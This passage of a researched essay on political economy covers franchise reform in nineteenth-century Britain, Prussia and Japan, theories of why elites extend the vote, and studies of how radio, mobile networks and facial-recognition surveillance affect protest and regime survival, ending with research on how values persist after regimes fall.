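The number of people who voted rose more sharply in 1832 than the number entitled to vote, because many seats had previously been uncontested. According to figures reproduced by the University of Warwick, 74,638 people voted in England and Wales in 1831 and 390,700 in 1832. Very few people therefore took part in the 1831 "referendum" on reform.

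The 1832 Act gave Manchester, Birmingham and Leeds their own MPs, but it did less to extend the vote to the people who worked there. In towns, men qualified to vote mainly by occupying a home worth at least £10 a year in rent, and rents were low in many industrial areas. Spychal calculates that in 1847 at most 9 per cent of men in Stoke, a pottery-making town, had registered to vote under this rule, compared with 25 per cent in the London borough of Lambeth. In Merthyr Tydfil, a centre of iron-making in Wales, one man in sixteen could vote.

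Spychal's figures also show that the share of men with the vote changed little between the mid-1830s and the mid-1860s, when Britain built most of its main railway lines. The franchise therefore did not grow steadily with the economy.

### Why did the elite share power?

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. In their account, the rich could not simply pay the poor to stay calm because nobody would have trusted the payments to continue.

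Suppose workers earn 10 a year. They would get 14 if the government taxed the rich as heavily as workers wanted, and 12 after a revolution, which would destroy part of the country's wealth. They can organise a revolt only in some years. The rich can offer them 14 in those years, but will stop paying once the danger has passed. If revolt is possible in one year out of four, workers can expect an average of 11 and will prefer revolution. Giving them the vote prevents revolution, because they can then make sure they get 14 every year. If revolt is possible in three years out of four, workers can expect an average of 13 without the vote, so the rich can keep power by paying them.

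Surprisingly, this implies that a well-organised working class may be less likely to win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced social insurance but delayed full democracy. The example is simplified, however, because workers who expected to get the vote in the next crisis might accept a payment in this one, which would tempt the rich to keep postponing reform.

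Fear of revolution influenced the reform of 1832. Grey told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". But the reform does not fit the model well, because in the model extending the vote reassures the poor only if they become a majority of voters, and the 1832 Act left about 82 per cent of men in England and Wales without a vote. More plausibly, the Whigs wanted to win over the middle class before it could join forces with the labourers.

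Ben Ansell and David Samuels give the middle class a larger role in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014). They argue that people with new industrial wealth want the vote to protect themselves from a state that the old elite controls. Across countries, they find democracy more likely to emerge where income inequality is high, which they take as a sign of a growing industrial class, and less likely where a few people own most of the land. Britain in 1832 fits their argument well. Middle-class associations helped organise the final protests, and the people they represented gained the most. In 1846 Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, the tariffs that kept grain prices high for the benefit of landowners.

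In a 2004 article, Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that part of the elite wanted a larger electorate because it would improve government. After 1832 some constituencies had about 300 voters and others had more than 20,000. A politician can win over 151 people out of 300 with jobs and favours. The same budget buys very little for each of 10,001 people, so the politician does better to promise drains and clean water, which benefit everyone. Existing voters who had missed out on the favours would therefore gain from a larger electorate.

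The reform of town government in 1835 supports this theory, but evidence on spending is less favourable. Toke Aidt, Martin Daunton and Jayasri Dutta compared English and Welsh towns between 1868 and 1886. Towns with a moderately wide local franchise spent less on amenities such as sewers and water than towns with a narrow one, and spending was higher again only where the franchise was wider still. Middle-class taxpayers seem to have used their votes to keep local taxes down.

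Unrest and competition between parties are both good explanations for the Reform Act of 1867. Several attempts at reform failed in the 1850s, when there was little unrest. In 1866 there was an economic downturn, and a political meeting in London's Hyde Park turned into a riot. The following year a Conservative government passed a wider reform than the Liberal bill that the Conservatives had just helped to defeat. Some historians believe that the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli hoped for the new voters' support. Acemoglu and Robinson object that the Act increased the electorate by 145 per cent in the towns, where the Conservatives were weak, and by only 45 per cent in the counties, where they were strong. They conclude that Disraeli accepted reform as inevitable and tried to limit the damage to his party. Their explanation fits these figures better, but even if it is right, competition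 between parties shaped the Act.

The threat theory fits Britain's 1918 reform less well than reforms in other countries. Many men had lacked the vote because they lived with their parents, had moved recently or were in barracks. Peplow points out that they had never organised a campaign to get it. Politicians from all parties gave it to them because an election without the men fighting the war would have seemed unjust. In Germany and Sweden, by contrast, reform came amid serious unrest at the end of the war. Aidt, Leon and colleagues also find, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, that credible threats led to reform in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa. Threats of revolt therefore seem to be a common but not a necessary cause of reform.

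### Do richer countries become democracies?

Modernisation theory makes the broader claim that economic development itself brings democracy. Researchers have mostly tested this by comparing countries. Aidt and Franck's *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise* studied MPs' votes on the Reform Act and found limited support for the theory.

In *Income and Democracy* (2008), Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson and Pierre Yared used data from 1960 to 2000. In a simple comparison, a doubling of income per person goes with a long-run rise of about 0.17 on a democracy scale from 0 to 1. With country fixed effects, the rise is about 0.01 and is not statistically significant. Richer countries were more democratic, but countries that grew faster did not move further towards democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that events centuries ago put some countries on a path to both wealth and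 democracy.

The political scientist Carles Boix replied in 2011 with data going back to the early nineteenth century, and found a link between income and democracy even with country fixed effects. The period matters because many rich countries already had the highest democracy score in 1960, so growth could not raise their scores further. Data that begin in 1960 also leave out the decades in which these countries industrialised and became democracies.

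Boix's longer data are more relevant to industrialisation, but fixed effects control for less over a longer period. They remove only the features of a country that stay the same, and few do over two centuries. If rising literacy, for example, made a country both richer and more democratic, Boix's method would still show a link between income and democracy.

Income also cannot explain the timing of the biggest changes. According to *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (Boix, 2023), about a fifth of independent states had competitive elections and votes for all men in 1914. That share rose to 42 per cent (28 countries) after the First World War, but only 13 countries were left by 1940, and incomes did not double and then halve over those years.

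Boix now argues that the kind of industry matters as well as the level of income. Early factories relied on unskilled workers and kept wages low. Labour's share of British national income fell from about 60 per cent in 1800 to 45 per cent by 1845, and property owners had good reason to fear what poor voters would do. Twentieth-century factories needed workers who could read instructions and maintain machines, so wages rose and the rich had less to fear from elections.

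Boix therefore expects falling inequality to make democracy easier, while Acemoglu and Robinson expect rising inequality to force reform. Britain's reform of 1867 cannot decide between these views until historians agree on whether inequality was rising or falling. Acemoglu and Robinson cite an estimate that the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, rose from 0.40 in 1823 to 0.63 in 1871. Boix reports that the richest fifth's share of income fell from 63 per cent in 1801 to 58 per cent in 1867.

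### Prussia and Japan

Prussia, the largest German state, industrialised without giving ordinary people much political power. From 1849 it divided voters into three classes by how much tax they paid. Each class paid a third of the total and chose a third of the electors, who chose the members of parliament. In 1908 about 4 per cent of voters were in the first class and 82 per cent in the third, so a first-class vote counted about twenty times as much as a third-class vote.

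As Prussia industrialised, some of the power conferred by its three-class franchise moved from landowners to factory owners, although the franchise itself stayed the same. It favoured whoever paid the most tax, and in industrial districts that was usually factory owners. Sascha Becker and Erik Hornung studied votes in the Prussian parliament between 1867 and 1903 and found that members from districts with more unequal voting power supported more liberal policies, especially where there was large-scale industry. Many accounts treat the franchise as a tool of the Junkers, the landowning nobles of eastern Prussia. They did benefit from it, because voting was public, so landlords could see how their workers voted, and the growing cities gained few extra seats.

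After 1871 all German men over 25 could also vote for the national parliament, but that parliament could not appoint ministers. The Junkers kept much of their influence through the army, the civil service and their alliance with industrialists. The three-class vote ended in the revolution of November 1918, after Germany's defeat.

In Japan the political revolution came before industrialisation. Samurai from a few western domains overthrew the shogun, the country's military ruler, in 1868, partly in response to foreign pressure. The new leaders abolished the domains in 1871 and ended the samurai's hereditary stipends in 1876. They removed their own class's privileges but kept power for themselves. When Japan held its first national election in 1890, only about 1 per cent of the population could vote.

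A small group of elder statesmen went on choosing Japan's prime ministers for decades, although the constitution did not mention them. All men over 25 got the vote in 1925, but the military and the bureaucracy remained largely independent of parliament. After Japan's defeat in 1945, the American-led occupation imposed a new constitution that abolished the nobility, and a land reform transferred most rented farmland to the tenants.

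At least part of the old elite kept power as Prussia and Japan industrialised. Prussia's landowners shared power with industrialists, while Japan's leaders sacrificed the rest of their class and directed industrialisation themselves.

### Did the old families stay rich?

The historian Arno Mayer argued in *The Persistence of the Old Regime* (1981) that landed nobles still dominated Europe's governments, armies and high culture in 1914. He attributed the end of the old order to the two world wars rather than to industrial capitalism.

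Evidence on wealth supports Mayer's timing for Britain. Bond and Morton's *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* studied the wealth that hereditary peers left at death and found that decline began only after the First World War. Historians used to date the decline to the fall in farm prices in the late nineteenth century, but the paper found no link between peers' wealth and the price of farmland.

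Mayer's thesis is less convincing about political power. France had been a republic since 1870, and in Britain the House of Lords lost its power to veto most laws in 1911. Lord Salisbury, who left office in 1902, was the last prime minister to govern from the Lords.

Aristocrats could also stay rich while becoming a smaller part of the rich. *The Breakdown of the English Society of Orders* (Ebert, Heldring and colleagues, 2025) compares individual wealth in England before and after the Industrial Revolution. Titles and surnames explained significantly less of the variation in wealth afterwards, and the decline was much larger in the areas that industrialised most. This agrees with Bond and Morton's results if new people became rich alongside the old families without making them poorer.

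Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins concluded that neither industrialisation nor democracy had much effect on how strongly families passed on their social status. In a 2014 article, they compared how common rare surnames were at Oxford and Cambridge with how common they were in the population, over more than eight centuries. They estimated that the correlation in underlying status between parents and children was 0.75 to 0.85, compared with 0.2 to 0.6 in most studies of individual families, and that it had hardly changed since the Middle Ages. Over five generations, roughly the time from the first factories to the First World War, a family would keep a third of its advantage at a correlation of 0.8, but only 1 per cent at 0.4.

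Clark and Cummins think ordinary studies underestimate persistence because a single measure, such as income, captures a family's status imperfectly. Averaging over everyone with the same surname removes much of that error. Critics reply that a surname average also reflects things whole groups share, such as religion or region. If most people with a certain surname lived in a prosperous area, the name could keep its high status for centuries even if individual families rose and fell.

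Ebert and colleagues' results are evidence against the claim that industrialisation changed nothing, but they do not refute it, because the two studies measure different things. Ebert and colleagues measure how well names predict wealth, whereas Clark and Cummins measure access to two universities. Industrialisation may have widened access to wealth more than access to elite education.

### Decades of delay, then war

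The time between a new technology and a change in formal power depends on which dates we choose, but in these cases it was always long.

| Early sign of industry | Change in formal power | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's first water-powered cotton mill, 1771 | Manchester gets its own MPs, 1832 | 61 years |
| | Many urban workers get the vote, 1867 | 96 years |
| | Nearly all men get the vote, 1918 | 147 years |
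| Prussia's first railway, 1838 | Three-class vote ends, 1918 | 80 years |
| Japan's first large modern silk mill, 1872 | All men over 25 get the vote, 1925 | 53 years |
| | New constitution abolishes the nobility, 1947 | 75 years |

Farm labourers waited almost as long for the vote as factory workers did. Many first got it in 1884, 98 years after Meikle invented the threshing machine and 54 years after the Swing riots.

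Industrialisation alone does not explain when countries reformed. Britain, Prussia and Sweden all made major reforms in 1918, although Britain had begun to industrialise several decades before the other two. The First World War is the obvious common cause. Germany's defeat led to mutiny and revolution, and the fear of revolution spread to Sweden, which had been neutral. In Britain, the 1918 Act lowered the voting age to 19 for men who had served in the war and took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years.

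The Second World War did even more damage to what remained of the old elites in Germany and Japan. In 1945 the authorities in the Soviet zone of Germany confiscated all estates larger than 100 hectares, including those of the local Junkers. The Junkers' lands farther east went to Poland and the Soviet Union. Military occupation led to these losses, which the previous century of industrialisation had not brought about.

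Even so, industry may have changed the political effects of military defeat. Napoleon crushed Prussia in 1806, before it had many factories or a large urban working class. The government responded by abolishing serfdom, but the Junkers kept their political position and gained land, because many peasants had to give up part of theirs in exchange for their freedom. When Germany faced defeat in 1918, it had millions of industrial workers and conscripts, and the monarchy fell within days of the first mutinies.

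## Do new communications media weaken governments or strengthen them?

Communications technologies change who has information, whereas factories changed who had wealth. Citizens can use them to learn what their government is doing and organise against it, but the government can also use them to monitor its citizens. Researchers have found both effects, and which one dominates depends largely on who controls the medium.

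Studies of this question variously measure what people think of those in office, whether they protest, and whether the regime falls. These outcomes are easy to confuse. A government can become unpopular without facing protests, and it can survive very large ones. Most of the good evidence is about opinion and protest.

### Writing as a tool of rulers

One of the oldest information technologies seems to have helped rulers more than their subjects. In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (Princeton University Press, 2020), the political scientist David Stasavage studies what he calls early democracy, in which rulers needed the consent of the people or of local notables. According to Democracy Digest, he argues that it flourished where rulers knew little about what people were growing and had few ways to find out.

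Suppose a ruler wants 30 per cent of a village's harvest but doesn't know whether the harvest was 100 sacks or 60. If the ruler assumes 100 and demands 30 sacks, a village that grew only 60 loses half its crop, and its people may hide grain or leave. If the ruler assumes 60 and demands 18, a village that grew 100 hands over 12 sacks too few. The ruler does better to ask the villagers how much they grew, and they will want a say in government in return. A ruler with land surveys, written accounts and officials to keep them has less need to ask.

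Richardson (2023), in *Review of The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, mentions two of the book's examples. In Mesopotamia under the Third Dynasty of Ur, a few people monopolised writing and used it to control the many. In China, a standard script introduced in the third century BC strengthened the bureaucracy and made long-distance communication easier. Medieval European rulers had no comparable tax bureaucracy and needed consent more often. A review for the Cato Institute notes that conquerors could avoid democracy by co-opting the officials they inherited.

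Causation could also run the other way, because a state with many officials has more use for writing. Writing also did not always favour rulers. Democratic Athens carved laws and decrees on stone in public places, where citizens could read them or hear them read aloud.

### German radio under two governments

Germany in the 1930s is an unusually clear case, because control of radio changed hands within a few years. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with and without good access to radio. When the Weimar government introduced political news that favoured it, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with good access. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the broadcasts became pro-Nazi, and radio increased the Nazi vote in the campaign for that March's election, the last competitive one.

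Places with good reception may have differed from other places, for example by being closer to large cities. But most of those differences would have stayed the same between 1930 and 1933, so they cannot easily explain why the effect reversed. More likely, radio helped whichever side controlled it. Adena and colleagues found that the effect also depended on the audience, with Nazi broadcasts working best where antisemitism had a long history and backfiring where it did not.

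Radio broadcasts that favoured the Weimar Republic did not save it. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor when the Nazis were the largest party but had no majority, and Hitler then dismantled the constitution from inside the government. A medium can slow the growth of a party's vote without affecting whether the regime survives.

### Mobile internet and confidence in government

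Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, studied 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for people to browse the web and share videos on their phones. They combined coverage maps with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Regions got 3G at different times, so Guriev and colleagues could compare how opinion changed in regions that gained coverage with how it changed elsewhere.

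Over the decade, 39 per cent of people in an average region gained access. This reduced the share who had confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 per cent. Going from no coverage to full coverage would therefore reduce confidence by about 6 points.

Several checks suggest that 3G caused the fall in confidence. Confidence did not fall before coverage arrived. Frequent lightning strikes damage equipment and slow the spread of networks, so Guriev and colleagues also used lightning as an instrumental variable, which confirmed the result. Confidence in the local police, whose work people can see for themselves, did not change.

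3G reduced confidence in government only in countries where the internet was uncensored. Among these countries, the effect was stronger where the government controlled traditional media. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G increased approval of the government. We would expect this pattern if people were learning how well their government really behaved.

The comparison between censored and uncensored countries is less reliable than the main result. Countries that censor the internet differ from others in many ways, and people there may be afraid to tell an interviewer that they distrust the government, which could hide a real loss of confidence.

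In Europe the change in opinion also affected votes. Guriev and colleagues examined 102 parliamentary elections in 33 countries between 2007 and 2018. 3G expansion in an average district reduced the governing party's share of the vote by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists gained 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Better information about corruption cannot fully explain this pattern, because it should have helped all the opposition parties. Populists in government also lost votes as 3G spread, so the technology seems to have hurt whoever held office.

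### What if a government stopped censoring?

Results from uncensored countries might suggest that citizens of a censored one would turn against their government if they could bypass the censorship. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this with university students in Beijing. The study included 1,400 students and ran from 2015 to 2017, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a research brief from Stanford University. Chen and Yang gave randomly chosen students free tools for bypassing censorship, and temporarily encouraged some of them to visit foreign news sites.

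Free access alone did not lead students to look for politically sensitive information, but the encouragement did, and the encouraged students kept reading foreign news after it ended. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, they became more sceptical of the government, more pessimistic about the economy and more likely to plan to leave China. They passed on only a little of what they had learned to other students.

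Chen and Yang conclude that Chinese censorship could survive even if many citizens gained uncensored access. Students at Beijing universities are better placed than most people to read foreign news, so their lack of interest is informative even though they are not typical of the population. But the experiment took place in a fairly calm period, and demand for outside news could rise sharply in a crisis. It also measured attitudes and intentions, and a student who plans to emigrate may be less likely to join a protest at home.

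### Phones and protest in Africa

Older mobile phones had a different effect. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2020) studied the spread of 2G networks across Africa between 1998 and 2012. These networks carried calls and text messages but very little internet. They compared small areas within the same country and, like Guriev and colleagues, used lightning to isolate the effect of coverage.

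Phones increased protest only during economic downturns. When a country's growth fell by one standard deviation, or about 4 percentage points, protests rose by 8 to 23 per cent more in areas with full phone coverage than in areas with none. The estimate depends on how protest is measured. The effect was larger in cities, in undemocratic countries and where the state had captured traditional media.

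In their summary for Microeconomic Insights, Manacorda and Tesei attribute about half of phones' effect on protest to better information and half to easier coordination. People have less to fear from joining a protest when they know that many others will turn up. But they also need a reason to protest, which may be why phones made no difference in good times.

2G had a quite different effect on opinion. Guriev and colleagues found that governments were, if anything, slightly more popular in places with 2G coverage. They point out that these results are compatible, because surveys reflect majority opinion, whereas a motivated minority often organises the protests. Neither a fall in approval nor a rise in protests is therefore evidence of the other.

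African governments let the networks spread despite the risk of unrest, unlike the Habsburg emperor who refused a steam railway. Manacorda and Tesei suggest that the governments weighed this risk against the economic gains and possible political benefits.

### Facial recognition in China

A medium that helps people organise also records who they are and where they go. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on how governments use such records. It matches reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 to local police and security agencies' purchases of facial-recognition AI.

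Unrest led police to buy more of the software. When unrest in a prefecture (an area usually made up of a city and the surrounding counties) rose by one standard deviation, or roughly 18 incidents, purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 contracts, in the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after a police force bought the software, it hired fewer officers, and more of its new recruits worked at desks.

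It is harder to find out whether the software then reduced unrest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might show more unrest in places that have it. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest on a given day:

1. They used local weather, and whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day, to predict how much unrest each prefecture would have.
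2. They measured how much facial-recognition AI its security agencies had already bought.
3. They tested whether weather that favoured unrest produced less of it in prefectures with more AI.

A one-standard-deviation increase in AI weakened the effect of such weather by about a quarter. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no clear effect, so the result is unlikely to be explained by some local governments being richer or more modern. But the estimate is imprecise, as the published standard errors imply a 95 per cent range from about no reduction to a reduction of a half.

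Unrest responds less to weather where police have more AI, but total unrest is only slightly lower. In the same regression, when the weather is average, one standard deviation more AI goes with about 0.15 fewer incidents per quarter, compared with a mean of 2.4. That figure is less reliable as a causal estimate than the weather result, because police chose where to buy the software. The study is therefore better evidence that facial recognition dampens sudden outbreaks than that it makes a place much calmer overall.

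The purchases also paid for better software. Within two years of receiving its first security contract after a period of unrest, a firm had produced about 49 per cent more software products, including products for ordinary businesses. Such contracts also tripled the chance that a firm began exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, which challenges theories that autocrats must choose between new technology and political control. They do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

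A conference paper from August 2026, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, supports part of this result with different data. It used 8.2 million street-view images to map cameras and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests in China. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone reduced protests only within about 200 metres, and some of those protests may have moved a few streets away. This suggests that identifying organisers in advance matters more than making people feel watched. But the city-level link is a correlation, and cities that buy facial recognition may also police protests more heavily in other ways.

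### The limits of prediction

Some researchers doubt that surveillance can go much further. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out that serious opponents are rare, so even an accurate system mostly flags innocent people. Suppose ten people in a million are real threats and the system is right 99 per cent of the time. It will flag about 10,000 innocent people along with the ten. The police can tighten the criteria, but then they will miss more real opponents.

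Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that no advance in AI can remove this trade-off, but it can become much less severe. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 instead of one in 100, it would flag about ten innocent people. Cheap follow-up would also help the police. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, notes that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for a population of about 16 million. He argues that AI could do similar work at a fraction of the cost. This is a forecast, and nobody has yet measured how well such a system would work.

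Their other objections apply whatever the error rate. People who know what the system looks for can evade it by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. Local officials may hide bad news or exaggerate threats to please their superiors, and software trained on their reports will repeat the distortions. Officials can also abuse surveillance in ways that create the anger it is supposed to contain. In Henan province in 2022, they reportedly used the health-code system, meant to control Covid-19, to stop bank depositors from travelling to a protest.

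*AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) reports that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising even as digital control has deepened. This is evidence against the view that China's government has already found a way to prevent protest. It doesn't contradict *AI-tocracy*, because protest might have risen faster without surveillance, as Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge.

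### Selling surveillance abroad

Carrozza and colleagues think the danger may be greater in countries that are only partly democratic. China built its system over decades on top of neighbourhood committees and local party officials. A government without such a network can now buy some of the same capabilities ready-made.

Trade data give this some support. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 deals to import surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, of which Chinese firms made 250 and American firms 215. The sellers had different customers, as the average number of deals per importing country shows:

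| Importing country | Deals with Chinese firms | Deals with American firms |
|---|---|---|
| Strong democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Weak democracies and autocracies | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Weak democracies and autocracies were especially likely to buy surveillance equipment from China in years of unrest, but mature democracies were not. These purchases also coincided with a decline in the quality of political institutions. The equipment may not have caused the decline, because a leader who wants to weaken the courts and the opposition might buy it as part of the same effort.

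Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a study which found that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, including over $470 million in Nigeria. Manacorda and Tesei's data end in 2012, before most of this technology was in use, so their results on phones and protest in Africa may no longer hold.

### Do regimes fall?

There is very little evidence on whether any of these media bring regimes down or keep them in place. One reason is that the best studies compare districts, prefectures or small areas within a country, where many other conditions are similar. But every part of a country normally has the same national regime, so these comparisons cannot measure a medium's effect on whether that regime survives.

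Comparisons between countries can test whether surveillance helps autocracies survive, but regimes are too few and fall too rarely for a modest effect to show up. The median autocracy since 1946 lasted 14 years, which implies a yearly risk of falling of about 5 per cent if the risk is constant. Suppose surveillance reduced this risk by a fifth in 50 autocracies, and another 50 had no surveillance. After ten years, about 16 of the first group and 20 of the second would have fallen. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, even if governments had adopted surveillance at random.

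In most individual cases, the regime did not change. Guriev and colleagues describe Klaus Iohannis, whom Romanians elected in 2014, as a "Facebook President", but he won office under the existing constitution. They also cite a 2015 study by Luke Miner as evidence that the internet helped end a 40-year monopoly on power in Malaysia. In the 2008 election, the ruling coalition lost the two-thirds majority that had let it amend the constitution alone, but it stayed in government for another ten years.

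In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid-19 lockdowns. Surveillance did not prevent the protests, and in December the government dropped most restrictions. It then detained some protesters, and the regime did not change. After the protests of 2022 in Iran, the government installed AI-driven cameras to enforce its dress code for women. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the cameras did not keep millions of people from joining an uprising in January 2026, and the regime survived it by using extreme violence. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000. If they are right, the regime's survival depended more on the loyalty of armed men than on the cameras.

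East Germany's collapse in 1989 also suggests that surveillance alone cannot save a regime. Despite the Stasi's size, the ruling party lost power within months once the Soviet Union made clear that its troops would not intervene.

Surveillance equipment may outlast the government that bought it. Carrozza and colleagues warn that a facial-recognition network linked to a national identity database is hard to remove, whoever is in power. A new government could inherit it as conquerors once inherited tax bureaucracies. East Germans avoided this by occupying Stasi offices from December 1989, while the new authorities were still deciding what to do with the agency.

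## Do the values of early rulers outlast their regimes?

East Germans forced the Stasi to close within months, but many kept the old regime's view of what a government owes its citizens. Such cases are useful because a regime in power can use fear, propaganda and control over careers to make people profess its values. If those values are still common decades after the regime has gone, something else must be sustaining them. Families seem to pass on some values for a generation or two, though much of what a regime stood for disappears with it.

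### East Germans' view of the state

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)*, compared East and West Germans' answers to a household survey in 1997 and 2002. Respondents said whether the state or private bodies should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people who need care. East Germans favoured the state more, especially the older ones, who had lived longest under communism. About a third of the gap arose because the East was poorer and gained more from redistribution, according to NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* (2006). Based on the pace of change, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln expected East and West German views to converge in 20 to 40 years.

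Interviewers repeated the questions in 2017, and by then convergence had slowed sharply. In 1997 East Germans had been 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to favour state provision, depending on the question. That gap shrank by 3.6 to 6.5 points in the next five years. On support for the sick, it shrank by only 1.5 points in the fifteen years after that, to 9.8 points. At that pace it would take another 98 years to close. The same calculation gives 144 years for support in old age, but only about eight for support for the unemployed. These estimates are unreliable because most of the changes after 2002 were too small to distinguish from chance, and they depend heavily on the period used to measure the pace.

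West Germans also became more favourable to the state over these two decades, which accounts for part of the convergence. Among people who answered in all three years, views did not converge significantly after 2002. Most of the later change came from young people replacing old ones.

People could reject the regime and still share its support for state provision. East Germans who had joined the protests of 1989–90 favoured state provision more than West Germans did on four of the five questions. Yet in the free election of March 1990, the successor to the ruling party won only about 16 per cent of the vote.

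Some of the difference between East and West Germans predates communist rule. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, point out that the border between East and West Germany followed old provincial boundaries. In December 1924, left-wing parties won about 41 per cent of the vote in the counties that later became East Germany and 25 per cent in those that became West Germany. About a fifth of the East's population moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and these migrants wanted a smaller role for the state than even the West Germans they joined. The people who stayed would therefore have favoured a larger role for the state even if the regime had changed nobody's mind.

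The larger gap among older people doesn't rule out this objection. They had spent more years under communism, but the people who left before 1961 also came from the older generations, so their departure could have produced the same pattern. Individual East Germans moved towards western views on three of the five questions between 1997 and 2002, which is better evidence. It suggests that living under a system affects what people want from the state, although it is unclear how much of the remaining gap is due to communism.

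### Old imperial borders

The Habsburg Empire, which ruled much of central Europe from Vienna, collapsed in 1918. Its old border runs through five present-day countries, as Becker and Woessmann (2013) explain in *The Habsburg Empire and the long half-life of economic institutions*. Within each country, people on both sides of the old border have lived under the same formal institutions for about a century.

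In *The empire is dead, long live the empire!*, Becker, Boeckh and colleagues compared people living close to the former Habsburg border, on both sides of it, using a survey that VoxEU dates to 2006. Those on the former Habsburg side trusted the courts and police more and reported less corruption in them. The same comparison at imaginary borders some distance away did not show these differences. Trust in other people in general did not show the same pattern either, which suggests that the empire's legacy concerns dealings with the state rather than a more trusting culture.

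Russia, Prussia and Austria ruled separate parts of Poland until 1918, with borders that changed little after 1815. In a 2015 article, Irena Grosfeld and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya compared places just on either side of those borders. They found that differences in income, industry, education, corruption and trust in government had largely disappeared. But people in the former Austrian part were more religious and believed more strongly in democracy than their neighbours in the former Russian part. The former Prussian part also still had more railways than the Russian one.

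The two studies disagree about trust and corruption, at least for Poland. The Habsburg study covers five countries, so its overall result may come mainly from the other four. The Polish results also suggest why some legacies last. Families and parishes could keep up religious practice under any government, and railway lines stayed where the Prussians had built them. Trust in officials, by contrast, depends on how they behave, and since 1918 people on both sides of the old borders have mostly dealt with the same state.

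### How parents pass on values

In a 2001 article, the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier proposed a model of how values pass from one generation to the next. Parents want their children to share their values, and they succeed in teaching them with probability *d*. If they fail, the child copies someone at random from the wider society. If a share *q* of society holds the parents' value, the chance that the child ends up with it is:

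*d* + (1 − *d*)*q*

Teaching children a value takes effort, and parents in a minority try harder at it than parents in the majority. A child of majority parents who copies a stranger will probably copy the parents' value anyway, so those parents can leave much of the teaching to society.

Suppose that after a regime falls, 20 per cent of parents still hold one of its values. Parents in both groups try to teach their children their own view, and their effort is proportional to the chance that the child would otherwise learn the other view from society. That chance is 80 per cent for minority parents and 20 per cent for majority parents. If their teaching succeeds at half those rates, it works 40 per cent of the time for the minority and 10 per cent for the majority.

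| | Parents who hold the old value | Other parents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of parents | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of teaching their own view directly | 40% | 10% |
| Chance that their child holds the old value | 52% | 18% |

In the next generation, about 25 per cent of people hold the old value, so it has spread even though nobody enforces it. If both groups care equally about passing on their views, it keeps spreading until half of society holds it, and it cannot die out in the model.

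That is too optimistic about minority values, many of which have vanished. One reason is that society is rarely neutral. Suppose the new government's schools and broadcasters halve the chance that a child picks up the old value outside the home, from 20 to 10 per cent. The share then falls to 16 per cent in a generation, or to 18 per cent if parents respond by trying harder to pass the value on. Whether a ruler's values survive may therefore depend heavily on who runs the schools afterwards.

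Among Germans born in the 1990s, who never lived under communism, those with at least one East German parent were more likely to want the state to support families and the old. Being born in the East made no detectable difference, which suggests that parents mattered more than surroundings. But the sample had fewer than 900 people, and the results for the other three questions were not significant. The two influences are also hard to separate, because most people with East German parents grew up in the East. And the comparison does not test whether parents in a minority try harder to pass on their values.

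### Elite families after revolution and war

China's Communists tried to cut this link between parents and children. Between 1947 and 1953 they took land from landlords and rich peasants, about 6 per cent of the rural population, and gave it to poorer households. The Gini coefficient for land within counties fell from about 0.5 to 0.1. Children inherited their family's class label, which kept many children of landlords and rich peasants out of higher education during the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76.

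The old elite's grandchildren nevertheless regained an income advantage. Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020) examined why in *Persistence Despite Revolutions*, a revision of their study of Chinese families. Hidden wealth is an unlikely explanation, because the old landed families were more likely than others to go hungry in the famine of 1959–61. Attitudes are a more plausible explanation. The grandchildren are more likely than others to say that success depends on hard work, and they work about 235 more hours a year. These differences are largest among those who live with their parents and almost disappear among those whose parents died early, as we would expect if parents passed on their values.

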